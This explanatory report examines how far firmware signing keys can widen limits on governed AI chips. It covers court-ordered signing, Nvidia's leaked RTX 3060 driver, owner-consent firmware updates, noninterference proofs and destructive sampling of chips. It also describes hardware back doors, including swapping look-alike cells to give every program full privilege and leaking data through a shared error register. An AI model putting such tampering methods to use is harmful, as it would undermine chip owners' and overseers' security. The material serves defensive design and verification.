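A data diode keeps working even if the vendor signs hostile firmware, because the receiving end of the fibre has no transmitter and firmware can't add one. Most of the limits inside a chip are easier to remove. A limit enforced by code doesn't bind a signing key if the key's holder can replace that code without anyone else's approval. For example, if the vendor's firmware contains a check that stops the management controller from reading the accelerator's memory, the vendor's engineers can delete the check, sign the result and release it as an update that every chip will accept.

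This is true however honest the vendor is, because a buyer may run the chips for five years, and in that time somebody could buy the vendor, steal its key or get a court to order a signature. But the argument only holds if the vendor's signature alone is enough for the chip to run new firmware. If the chip also requires the owner's approval, the same check does limit the vendor.

### Tracing each limit to something fixed

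A designer can turn this argument into a procedure and apply it to every limit in the permission table:

1. Name whatever enforces the limit, such as a circuit, a register or a program.
2. Find out who can change it, and which signatures they would need.
3. Find out what it depends on, such as the code that sets the register, and repeat the first two steps for that.
4. Stop on reaching something that nobody can change.

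A signer who can change anything along the way without help can widen the limit.

A small example chip has four parts. The boot ROM checks the vendor's firmware, which runs the management controller. The vendor's firmware then checks and loads policy firmware, a short program that applies the oversight body's rules. A wired licence gate checks licences. The policy key on this chip can sign code, which the earlier permission table didn't allow.

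| Limit | What enforces it | What that depends on | Who can widen it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence can only add to the allowance | Wired gate | Nothing changeable | Nobody |
| Only the vendor key can approve vendor firmware | Boot ROM | Nothing changeable | Nobody |
| Only the policy key can approve policy firmware | Vendor firmware | Vendor's signature | Vendor |
| The cap on cluster size stays between 8 and 1,024 chips | Policy firmware | Policy key's signature, which vendor firmware checks | Oversight body or vendor |
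| Vendor firmware can't read the accelerator's memory | Address filter | Registers that vendor firmware sets | Vendor |

In any secure boot chain, whoever controls an early stage controls everything after it. The vendor can therefore change the cap on cluster size, even though it has no official say over it. It only has to sign firmware that accepts policy firmware from anyone, then write its own policy firmware.

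Three changes would stop a firmware signer from widening the small chip's limits later. The boot ROM could check the policy firmware itself. A hardwired comparator could reject any cap outside the range before the cap takes effect. The boot ROM could also set the address filter's registers and lock them until the next restart. Every row of the table would then trace back to fixed hardware, and the last column would read "nobody" in every row. But nobody could correct a mistake in those parts either.

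Outsiders may not be able to finish the procedure on a real chip. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a separate "CEC device" that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot from it. To find out who can change a limit in that firmware, an outsider would therefore also need to know who can change the CEC's own code and keys. Petrie found public documentation on AI chip security quite limited, so that information may not be public. A cautious buyer would assume that the vendor can widen any limit for which this information is missing.

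### If both signers act together

To account for collusion, the designer can repeat the procedure as if one person held both keys. Any limit that relies on the other signer's refusal then fails. The limits on the repaired small chip still hold, because the silicon ultimately enforces all of them. On the chip in the permission table, the two signers could together replace the policy key, but the new key would have the same powers as the old one.

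Two programs can also do more together than either can alone. Suppose the policy firmware may inspect the workload but has no outside connection, while the vendor firmware runs the network port but can't see the workload. If both can use one 8-bit error register, the policy firmware can write stolen data there and the vendor firmware can send it out. At 1,000 readings a second, that is about 86 megabytes a day from each chip, or 8.6 terabytes from 100,000 chips. A designer who applied the procedure to only one key at a time would miss this leak.

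The two signers could act together without conspiring, since both may answer to the same government. If an American chipmaker holds the vendor key and an American export regulator holds the policy key, the same legislature can direct both. *Resourced Authority* calls custody of the licence-signing key a "first-class trust assumption", and on a two-key chip that assumption has to cover both keys.

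The proposed Chip Security Act is an example of how a law might require a new function. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would have sellers verify where advanced AI chips are through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version in which the mechanism may be "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled". In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

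Location checks are useful against smuggling, but if the vendor can add them through firmware, a chip can gain the ability to report on its owner after the sale. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

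Aarne and Petrie suggest a design for states that don't trust each other. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. If each bloc signed code only for its own processor, neither could widen a limit alone. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it didn't expect the blocs to collude. The cost might rise from 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which seems bearable. More seriously, either bloc could stop the chips by making its processor's output differ.

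### When a court orders a signature

The US government has already tried to compel a company to sign software. After the San Bernardino terrorist attack of December 2015, the FBI couldn't unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to help and suggested that it supply a signed software file. The software had to disable the phone's auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove software delays between guesses.

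The order covered only delays "beyond what is incurred by Apple hardware", presumably because Apple couldn't remove the hardware's own delays by signing new software. If the hardware took a tenth of a second per guess, the FBI could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in 17 minutes and all million six-digit ones in 28 hours. With a ten-second hardware delay, the six-digit passcodes would have taken almost four months.

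Apple refused, arguing in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the technique could be used repeatedly "on any number of devices". The US Attorney for the Central District of California answered in the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that the file would contain the target phone's unique identifier, and that changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. The government was right that nobody could move the file to another phone, but Apple could still sign a new file for another phone, and a court could order it to.

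Signing also takes little work. Apple estimated that it would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In a footnote, the government said it hadn't demanded Apple's source code and "private electronic signature" because it expected Apple to like that even less. It offered handing them over as an alternative that would need less work from Apple's programmers, and cited a case in which an appeals court upheld sanctions against a company that had failed to comply with an order that included producing its private encryption key.

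No court settled whether the government could do this. In New York, Orenstein (2016) refused a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, finding that the government hadn't shown that the All Writs Act of 1789 allowed it. In California, the government got into the phone without Apple's help, according to Clearinghouse, an online collection of court cases. The US District Court for the Central District of California then denied both sides' motions as moot in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

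A buyer of AI chips therefore can't count on American law to protect the vendor key, and other countries have their own laws. A vendor is in a much better position if its signature can't widen a limit, because a court order forcing it to sign wouldn't widen the limit either.

The case also bears on whether signed firmware should name a particular device. Naming the device, as Apple does, stops a dangerous file from spreading, which suits a command that opens a debug port on one chip. But for ordinary firmware, it would make a special build for one customer look normal. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves someone signed an update, but proving that nobody signed one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. It would be safer for every chip of a model to run the same published file. The vendor could still write code that behaved differently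 on one customer's chips, but every other customer would have a copy to examine.

### Where a limit can be kept

| Where the limit is kept | Who can widen it after sale | How |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Nobody with a signature | Someone would have to alter the chip physically |
| Boot ROM | Nobody with a signature | An attacker would need to find a flaw in its code |
| Fuses | Anyone who can write the unused ones | Set a fuse that grants a new power |
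| Registers locked at boot | Anyone who can change the code that sets them | Sign startup code that writes different values or skips the lock |
| Signed firmware | Its signer | Sign a new version |
| A vendor's server | The vendor, or anyone who controls the server | Change the server's settings without touching the chip |

A limit kept on a server is the weakest, partly because the owner never receives a file to inspect. Apple's iPhone update system partly works this way. Its server adds a phone's identifier to the operating system before signing it, so the server's settings can determine which phones get which version.

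A fuse can't be reset once it is set, so it makes a limit permanent only if setting it removes a power. If setting it grants a power, the limit lasts only until someone sets the fuse. For example, a factory test mode stays closed if the factory closed it by setting a fuse, but if setting a fuse opens the mode, a vendor who can write fuses can open it years later. This is why the permission table forbids writing any other fuse.

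Dormant functions like that test mode also complicate the definition of restrict-only, which compares what the chip permits with *F*, the functions it had when it left the factory. If *F* includes everything in the silicon, a policy key could switch on an unused monitoring circuit and still count as restrict-only. *F* should therefore contain only the functions that work on delivery. The designer should remove each dormant function or show that no signed command can enable it.

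In 2021, for example, Nvidia limited its RTX 3060 graphics card to half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that gamers could buy more of the cards. The silicon could mine at full speed, and Nvidia relied on code to prevent it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* quotes a company spokesman saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

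Less than a month after the launch, Nvidia accidentally removed much of the limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that Nvidia released a developer driver, 470.05, without the complete limiting code. The cards accepted it because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. Some other checks still worked, including one for cards on the narrow connections that miners often use.

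Nvidia's fix applied only to new cards, so owners of earlier cards could keep using the faulty driver indefinitely. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or later. Smith guessed that Nvidia had set a fuse or two to make the new cards reject old firmware, and that the newer firmware would require a newer driver.

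Driver 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several branches at once. A rule that rejected any version below 466.27 would have let the faulty driver, 470.05, through. A chip needs a security number, separate from the marketing version, that rises with every release that matters for security.

This mistake pleased at least the card owners who mined cryptocurrency. If governed AI chips used firmware licensing, a similar mistake could free thousands of them from their licences. A deliberate firmware release could also activate a function that owners didn't want, and the chips would accept it just as readily.

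### Making the owner's approval necessary

Google's Pixel 2 phone lets a signer keep updating firmware without being able to impose an update. A tamper-resistant security module in the phone protects the keys used to decrypt the user's data. The module's firmware checks the user's password and limits how fast anyone can guess it. Willden (2018) explains in *Insider Attack Resistance* that this firmware can't be replaced without the correct password, even if the new version has a valid Google signature. Someone refurbishing a returned phone can force an update, but this wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the previous user's data.

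Google wanted to protect its staff as well as its users. Even when the signing keys are locked up, a few employees can still reach them, and criminals or governments might threaten or trick those employees. This design reduces what an attacker would gain by doing so.

*Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Mayrhofer, 2019) describes how two generations of Pixel phone restrict firmware updates. On the Pixel 2, small programs on an NXP security chip hold the secrets. Updating a program wipes its secrets, so Google installs a new program beside the old one and moves the secrets across when the user next needs them. The Pixel 3 uses Google's own security chip, Titan M, which has two firmware slots. New firmware goes into the inactive slot in an untrusted "hold" state, and only the user's passcode can make it active.

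Some of the protection is in Titan M's silicon. According to *Building a Titan* (Modadugu and Richardson, 2018), the chip uses a built-in public key to check the firmware at power-on, locks its flash memory so that nothing can modify the firmware, and then starts running it. The phone's side buttons are wired directly to Titan M, so a remote attacker can't fake a press.

The firmware already on the chip probably enforces the hold. Changing that firmware takes both Google's signature and the user's passcode, and the firmware itself checks the passcode, so the limit depends on the firmware it protects rather than on anything fixed. The limit is still sound if the first version enforced the hold as claimed and there is no way around the passcode check, because Google can't change the firmware alone. With the user's consent, Google can still make repairs, which a limit in wiring doesn't allow.

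An AI chip could copy most of this. The owner would sign the new firmware's hash with a consent key, and the chip would hold the firmware in an inactive slot until it received that signature. A forced update would erase the accelerator's memory and any stored keys, so a thief who forced one would get nothing. Erasing a phone's keys may make its data permanently unreadable, but an AI company usually has other copies of its weights, so it would lose only some work in progress.

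Google's design mainly protects a lost or stolen phone, whose user isn't there to enter the passcode. A user who enters the passcode after a routine restart may activate new firmware without thinking about it. Data-centre staff who approve updates in bulk could do the same, so approving new firmware should be a separate decision, preferably made after someone outside the vendor has examined the code. Even then, the owner may have only a compiled file and the vendor's description of it.

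A device's owner and its user can also be different parties. The San Bernardino phone belonged to the county that employed the attacker, and the county had consented to the search, but the passcode still blocked it because only the attacker had known it. A cloud company that rents out AI chips would normally hold the consent key and could approve firmware that read its customers' data. A customer with valuable weights would want to hold a second consent key for the length of the rental.

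The most serious difference is that a phone with old firmware keeps working. If an AI chip's licences require a minimum firmware version, as FlexHEG's could, the owner has to install the update or stop using the chip. With weekly licences, a company would have at most a week to examine a large piece of code before it had to install it or shut down its data centre, and most companies would install it. The example chip's licences therefore don't require a minimum version.

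Leaving it out doesn't remove all the pressure. A new driver may need new firmware, and an owner who can't update the driver may not be able to run new AI software. Aarne and Petrie also mention that chips with recent firmware could refuse to share advanced AI models with chips that lacked it. This pressure builds over months, which at least gives the owner time to look for another supplier.

### Rules about future rules

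Aarne and Petrie consider letting a ruleset restrict later rulesets. States might accept majority voting more readily if some rules were permanently forbidden. Without that protection, a majority could slow down a type of chip used mostly by one rival. But a principle such as not putting particular states at a disadvantage is hard to write precisely enough for a machine to check.

If a restriction is part of the ruleset it protects, the signers may be able to remove it with an update. Suppose the current ruleset rejects any successor that makes chips report to a server. The signers could first issue a harmless-looking update that omits this restriction, then add the reporting in the next one. To prevent this, the restriction would also have to reject any update that didn't preserve it, and the checker would have to identify such updates correctly. Restrictions on future rules are much stronger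 when the checker is in the boot ROM or wiring, where an update can't remove it.

A ratchet is simpler. It lets rules change in only one direction, and Aarne and Petrie describe one in which the rules can only become more permissive for owners. For a number, a circuit can do the checking. If a chip stores the highest cluster cap it has ever accepted, a comparator can reject any lower one:

*c*ₙₑᵥ ≥ *c*ₒₗ𝒹

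No comparator can determine whether one program is more permissive than another. Aarne and Petrie would leave that judgment to owners by making updates voluntary, so that owners install only those that benefit them. Nobody could then impose a rule that made the chips "phone home", but this works only if the old rules stay valid. If they expire every three months, as in FlexHEG's basic version, owners must again either install the update or stop using their chips.

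Regulators would usually prefer to start with permissive rules and add restrictions as evidence of danger appears. A ratchet in the owner's favour prevents this. It also prevents regulators from adding new kinds of enforcement or making owners fix a flaw they benefit from.

Aarne and Petrie can imagine one situation that would suit the ratchet. After a serious accident, governments might agree that advanced AI was dangerous without knowing how dangerous. New chips could initially block all workloads above a moderate size, and updates could then add exceptions for workloads that proved safe. The chips might go first to data centres that only ran approved models. Research could move to them after a pause. Even so, the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the original threshold if better algorithms made smaller workloads dangerous.

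### What nobody can widen, nobody can patch

Engineers have good reason to dislike fixed limits, because hardware has bugs. If the signature checker in a licence gate accepts forged licences, the regulator loses control of every chip with that gate, and no update can fix it. A repair route would allow a fix, but someone might also use it to widen a limit.

The usual reply is to lock very little code. Google does this in the Pixel 2, whose signature-checking software Willden describes as "tiny, isolated, and vetted with extreme thoroughness". A licence gate is simple enough for this, but a guarantee processor that has to recognise new training methods is not. Locking its code for five years would probably make it useless before anyone found a bug.

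Petrie also proposes putting several designs of security block on each chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could rely on a secret key shared with the authoriser, or use no cryptography at all. In the design without cryptography, each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce determines which 50 of them a licence must reveal. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would still need about a year of guessing to forge one.

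Using several different designs on one chip protects the regulator against an unpatchable flaw but leaves the owner somewhat worse off. Suppose a chip has three designs, and each has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that lets people forge licences. The chance that all three are flawed is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the chip needs all its blocks to work, so a flaw that wrongly stops any one of them stops the chip. If each design had an independent 5% chance of that kind of flaw, the owner would face a 14% chance of at least one. Designs in which the chip and the authoriser share a secret also give thieves something to steal from either of them.

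A better compromise is to allow repairs that can only tighten a limit. The designer puts a small programmable check in series with the fixed gate, so that the chip runs only if both agree:

| Fixed gate | Programmable check | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allows | Runs |
| Allows | Stops | Stops |
| Stops | Allows | Stops |
| Stops | Stops | Stops |

If researchers found a pattern in forged licences that the fixed gate accepted, the oversight body could sign a new check that rejected the pattern. Nothing it signed could make the chip run when the fixed gate blocked it. If the check could read only licences and counters, and could output only "allow" or "stop", it couldn't leak the owner's data either. The same arrangement would work for the vendor's access to memory, where a programmable filter behind the wired one could only block more requests, including those the wired filter had wrongly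 let through.

Fuses can tighten limits in the same way. A key's current powers are the ones it had on delivery, minus any that set fuses have revoked. Because nobody can reset a fuse, the key's powers can only shrink. Someone still has to authorise setting each fuse, since revoking the vendor's power to load firmware would end all future repairs.

Repairs to the programmable check could reasonably be compulsory, which would solve part of the install-or-stop problem. The oversight body can already stop the chip by withholding licences, so forcing an update to the check would give it little new power. However, a new check could stop the chip at once instead of when the licence ran out. A hardware timer could give the owner the same warning as before by delaying each new check for as long as a licence lasts, but an owner exploiting a flaw could then keep doing so until the timer ran out.

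This arrangement can't repair a gate that wrongly blocks the chip. If a bug made the gate reject every licence after the 1,024th, a chip using two a day would stop for good after about 17 months. The designer could include a second gate and a fuse that disables the first one, with wiring that prevents anyone from disabling both. Using the fuse would loosen the limits, but the factory would have built in every possible state, and a buyer could examine them all in advance. If both gates were faulty, the vendor would have to replace the chips.

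An unpatchable flaw would matter less at the frontier after a few years, as new chips replaced the flawed ones, although the old chips could go on doing other work for much longer. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. They allow another one to four years for manufacturers to add a change to all leading designs.

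Replacing a chip removes its good limits as well as its bad ones. Nothing built into today's chip can force the vendor to include the same address filter or licence gate in its next design, and a government that couldn't widen the old limits could ask for looser ones in the new chip. The new chip might even keep the old name. Nvidia told Smith that it would sell the revised RTX 3060 cards under the same label as the old ones.

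## How a buyer can check that the limits are in the silicon

A buyer can't rely on the name on the box, because two versions of a chip with different limits may share it. To trust the limits in the permission table, the buyer needs evidence for four claims:

1. The published design contains the limits.
2. The design works correctly, with no way round them.
3. The delivered chips match the design.
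4. The factory set each chip's fuses as the vendor says.

Design reviews and proofs can provide very convincing evidence about a chip's design files, but it is much harder to show that the thousands of chips in a data centre match those files.

### Reading the design

OpenTitan's boot ROM code and circuit descriptions are public, so a buyer's engineers could check a permission table against them row by row. Most commercial designs are closed. Aarne and Petrie also say that the security functions in these designs are often integrated with the manufacturer's other proprietary systems, that developers are in a hurry to ship, and that chip buyers aren't well equipped to judge the result. They find open projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 (an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs) more promising, although such projects usually have little money.

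An AI chip with an open security block would still be mostly closed. A buyer could read how Caliptra checks the vendor's firmware, but the accelerator's wiring determines what that firmware can reach afterwards. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a manufacturer could open dedicated blocks for audit and keep the rest private. On a two-key chip, the open part would have to include the licence gate, the address filter and every circuit that can request data from memory. A vendor might show some of those only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the buyer would then have to trust the reviewers.

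Reviewers can also miss a deliberate weakness in a fully public design. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that designers from rival countries justify every choice to each other, so that a choice nobody can justify stands out.

### Proving that data can't reach the licence gate

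For some limits, an engineer can do better than search for violations. The definition of restrict-only requires that nothing the chip outputs in response to a policy-signed message depends on the owner's data. For a licence gate, let *x* be everything that should affect its messages (the licences, plus the random bits for nonces), let *m* be the contents of the accelerator's memory, and let *O*(*x*, *m*) be the messages that the gate sends out. The engineer has to prove that

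*O*(*x*, *m*) = *O*(*x*, *m*′)

for every *x* and every pair of memory contents *m* and *m*′. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Testing can't establish it, because 80 GB of memory has about 2 to the power of 640 billion possible contents. A proof tool can cover them all at once:

1. The engineer loads two copies of the circuit into the tool.
2. Both copies receive the same licences and random bits, but their memories may differ in any way.
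3. The tool assumes that the registers in the two licence gates match, then searches for any case in which they differ one clock tick later.
4. If there is no such case, and the registers match at power-on, they will always match.

This proof would fail at first on Petrie's security block. The block's usage allowance falls as the owner's program runs, so the two counters can differ. The difference is a leak only if the counter affects something that leaves the chip, so the engineer would let the counters differ and prove that the nonces still match. If the block requested a new licence whenever its allowance ran low, the proof would fail again, this time correctly, because the timing of the requests would show outsiders how hard the chip was working.

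El-Hadedy's proof took 15 seconds, which suggests that this is practical for a small gate. The vendor's address filter is harder to check, because the tool needs an accurate model of every circuit that might copy data for the firmware.

A proof about the source code can also miss circuits that design tools add later. A common example is factory test circuits, which link registers into long chains so that a tester can read them. These chains are the kind of path the proof is supposed to exclude. The engineer should repeat the proof on the final list of gates and wires that goes to the factory. Even then, the model treats every signal as a one or a zero, so it leaves out power use, heat and interference between neighbouring wires.

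### Comparing the chip with the design

Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the design files on the way there, could alter the chip after the engineers finish their proof. Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of chips to catch this. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method on chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they changed the design files in 40 places and checked whether software could find the mismatches between the files and electron microscope images of the chips.

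The software found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build logic. That rate is good for a small chip, but on a chip with a billion cells it would produce about 330,000 false alarms, which someone would have to check. AI chips also have much finer features than the chips in the test. The researchers hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would help.

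Better microscopes may not be enough to catch every change. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with an improved method that caught all the original changes. They then looked for cells that an attacker could swap without anyone noticing. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into a map of its vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright spots, and compared the maps of cells that do different jobs. On the 28-nanometre chip, the maps of five pairs matched perfectly. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none.

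Many of the closest pairs do opposite things. An inverter turns a one into a zero, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to put a back door into a design for Ibex, the small processor core that OpenTitan uses. In the 28-nanometre version, swapping just two cells, without changing the wiring, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read secret keys. They simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it. A similar swap on a governed AI chip might make its address filter let every request through.

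Designers can defend against this by leaving the look-alike cells out of security circuits, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on area or speed. A buyer can also try every forbidden command on each delivered chip without damaging it. The altered Ibex would fail this test as soon as a program tried something without permission. An attacker could avoid that by making the back door wait for a secret trigger, such as a particular 128-bit number, that no tester would hit on by chance. But this would take many more swapped cells and leave more to find under the microscope.

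A factory can alter how a transistor behaves without changing any shapes on the chip, by changing the impurities it adds to the silicon. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes these changes as extremely difficult to find in practice on large, advanced chips. It cites an estimate that good images of a chip's contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Newer methods can make the impurities visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be expensive.

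Making the layout harder to alter also leaves some risk of tampering. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with a total of 23 designers tried to fix weaknesses in 7-nanometre layouts before manufacture, while three experts looked for ways to insert alterations. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

Ideally, a buyer would examine every chip without damaging it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no technique that can do this for a leading-edge chip, and no way to prove that two such chips are identical. X-ray imaging is the most promising approach. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory X-ray instrument that can resolve 160-nanometre features, compared with 300 nanometres or more for typical commercial instruments. Even a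 resolution of 160 nanometres is too coarse to show individual transistors on an AI chip.

Researchers have achieved far better resolution at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, enough to show tiny transistors, but the scan took 40 hours and covered only a small sample. The experiment captured about 14,000 resolution elements per second, each roughly a 4-nanometre cube. At that rate, scanning 800 square millimetres of chip to a depth of 5 micrometres would take about 140,000 years. Fattaruso reports that the 40 hours could in theory shrink to one, which would cut the time for the whole chip to about 3,500 years.

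### How many chips to destroy

With today's methods, then, a buyer has to destroy some chips to learn about the rest. If a share *p* of a large delivery is altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips contains at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips a buyer must sample for a 95% chance, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy | Value of those chips |
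|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

The sample size hardly depends on the size of the delivery, so large buyers have an advantage. A buyer who destroys 299 chips loses 3% of a 10,000-chip delivery but only 0.3% of a 100,000-chip one, and must also pay for the microscope work.

These figures assume that the inspectors recognise every altered chip. If they recognised 92.5%, the success rate in the Bochum test, the buyer would need 323 chips instead of 299. If the images did not show the alteration, no sample would be large enough.

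A clean sample also doesn't rule out a few altered chips. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip among 10,000, the buyer would have to destroy 9,500 of them. Harack and colleagues point out that random inspection works well if a cheat has to modify a lot of hardware, but badly if one modified chip could join a trusted group and read everyone's data. Random inspection is therefore a poor safeguard for an owner worried about stolen model weights.

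The buyer must draw the sample from its own delivery. Suppose a factory makes a million chips and an attacker alters 100 of the 10,000 going to one buyer. Then 1% of that buyer's chips are altered, but only 0.01% of the factory's output. An auditor who sampled 299 chips at the factory would have about a 3% chance of finding an altered one. The buyer should also choose the chips at random after they arrive, so that nobody can predict which ones it will destroy, and send them to a laboratory it chooses.

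The cheapest alteration is easier to catch by sampling. If someone changes the design files before the factory makes its masks (the stencils that print the circuit), every chip from those masks has the change. Imaging one chip would be enough to find it, as long as the change shows up in the images. To alter only 1% of the chips, the attacker would need a separate set of masks or some way to swap chips in transit.

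A designer could also put some of the limits on a separate chip that is easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues note that people can reliably image simple chips with much larger features, though such chips are slower. A licence gate doesn't need to be fast, so it could go on one of these older-style chips, but a cheating owner could disconnect it more easily. The address filter can't move to a separate chip because it has to sit between the vendor's firmware and the accelerator's memory.

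### Checking the fuses

Photographs of a few chips show little about the fuses in the others, because the factory sets the fuses chip by chip. The wiring is the same on every chip from one set of masks. This is another argument for putting the key that checks licences in the wiring, as Petrie prefers.

A chip can include its fuse settings in a signed attestation report. Harack and colleagues explain that attestation depends on the private key inside the chip. In one existing scheme, the manufacturer often writes the secret underlying that key into the chip after making it, and could keep a copy.

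A signed report therefore protects a buyer well against a dishonest reseller, who has none of the vendor's keys, but poorly against a dishonest vendor. If firmware reads the fuses, the vendor could fake a report without a copy of the secret, by signing firmware that reports false values. A fixed circuit should read the fuses instead.

When a fuse is meant to close off a feature such as the debug port, the buyer can test it by trying to use that feature. If the port responds on any chip, the factory didn't set the fuse correctly or the design is wrong. This test is easy enough to run on every chip. It can't show whether setting an unused fuse would reopen the port later, so the buyer has to check that in the design.

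### The Huawei evaluation centre

Even if the silicon is perfect, the chip's owner has to decide whether to approve the vendor's firmware, and will want to know that it is the code the reviewers read. Britain has tried to check this for telephone networks. In 2010, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned it, but the centre's permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. A board with members from the government, the telecoms industry and Huawei oversaw the centre.

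The inspectors had far more access than most chip buyers could expect. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) counted 38 staff, who completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. Their building held copies of customers' networks for testing, and Huawei had approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

But telephone equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that software tools build from source code. So HCSEC tried to build products from the source code it held and compare the results with Huawei's official releases. The builds had to be equivalent, though not necessarily identical. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's staff had been sending the centre only part of the code. By 2018, one product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the other software in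 their networks.

The inspectors traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier projects. Some of the tools were too old to be supported, and some could produce different results from the same source code. HCSEC couldn't recreate many of the build environments. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that it couldn't be confident that British networks were running the reviewed code. It offered only "limited assurance" until Huawei fundamentally changed the process. The board's previous report had described the same gap between source code and binaries, according to Computer Weekly.

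This could have happened without anyone hiding anything. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which led the technical oversight, didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

The next year's results were better, with matching builds for eight products, but each match took a special project and was not a routine result of Huawei's process. Huawei also supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four operators, and the inspectors had to analyse each version. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded further progress on matching, but the hardware arrived late for six of HCSEC's nine requests that year. The board said the delays did no harm and was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect.

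A buyer of AI chips could avoid some of this by making repeatable builds a condition of purchase. The owner would build the firmware from the reviewed source code and consent to an update only if the vendor's file matched. The vendor would have to share its source code and build tools, and a match wouldn't show that the code was safe. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018.

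### Two processors that must agree

Rival states might never accept each other's evidence. They would need less of it with Aarne and Petrie's pair of security processors, one from each bloc, because each bloc would have to trust only its own processor.

The circuit that compares the outputs still needs protection that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc building one. The comparison circuit could be small and simple, so the blocs could make it using an older process whose circuits inspectors can photograph. The two processors would also have to agree on any random number before using it, perhaps by combining one from each side, or their outputs would differ. This agreement would make it harder for either processor to hide stolen data in a nonce.

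If the second processor added 5% to the price of each chip, it would cost $15 million for 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, compared with $9 million to destroy 299 chips. The second processor protects every chip in the delivery against a back door in either processor, but not against one in the accelerator, unless all the accelerator's traffic has to pass through the pair.

Either bloc could still stop the chips by building in a trigger that makes its processor give a wrong output, and the owner might not be able to tell this from an ordinary fault. Adding a third processor and a majority vote would prevent any single bloc from doing this, but two blocs could then collude against the third.

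Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would have a strong incentive to make its rival's enclosures hard to open. They reject having each bloc build the other's guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

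## Whether such limits reassure buyers

Destroying 299 chips, or paying for a second processor, makes sense only if the evidence changes buyers' decisions. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would. No published survey asks companies or governments whether they would accept a policy key that can only restrict use. No known procurement rule treats such a key differently from any other remote control, and no large buyer has publicly said it would accept one. No chip of this kind is on sale, so there are no sales figures either.

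The indirect evidence is better. China has accused Nvidia of building remote controls into a chip, Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking, and the United States has twice had to persuade foreign users of its military technology that it wouldn't cut them off.

### The H20 dispute

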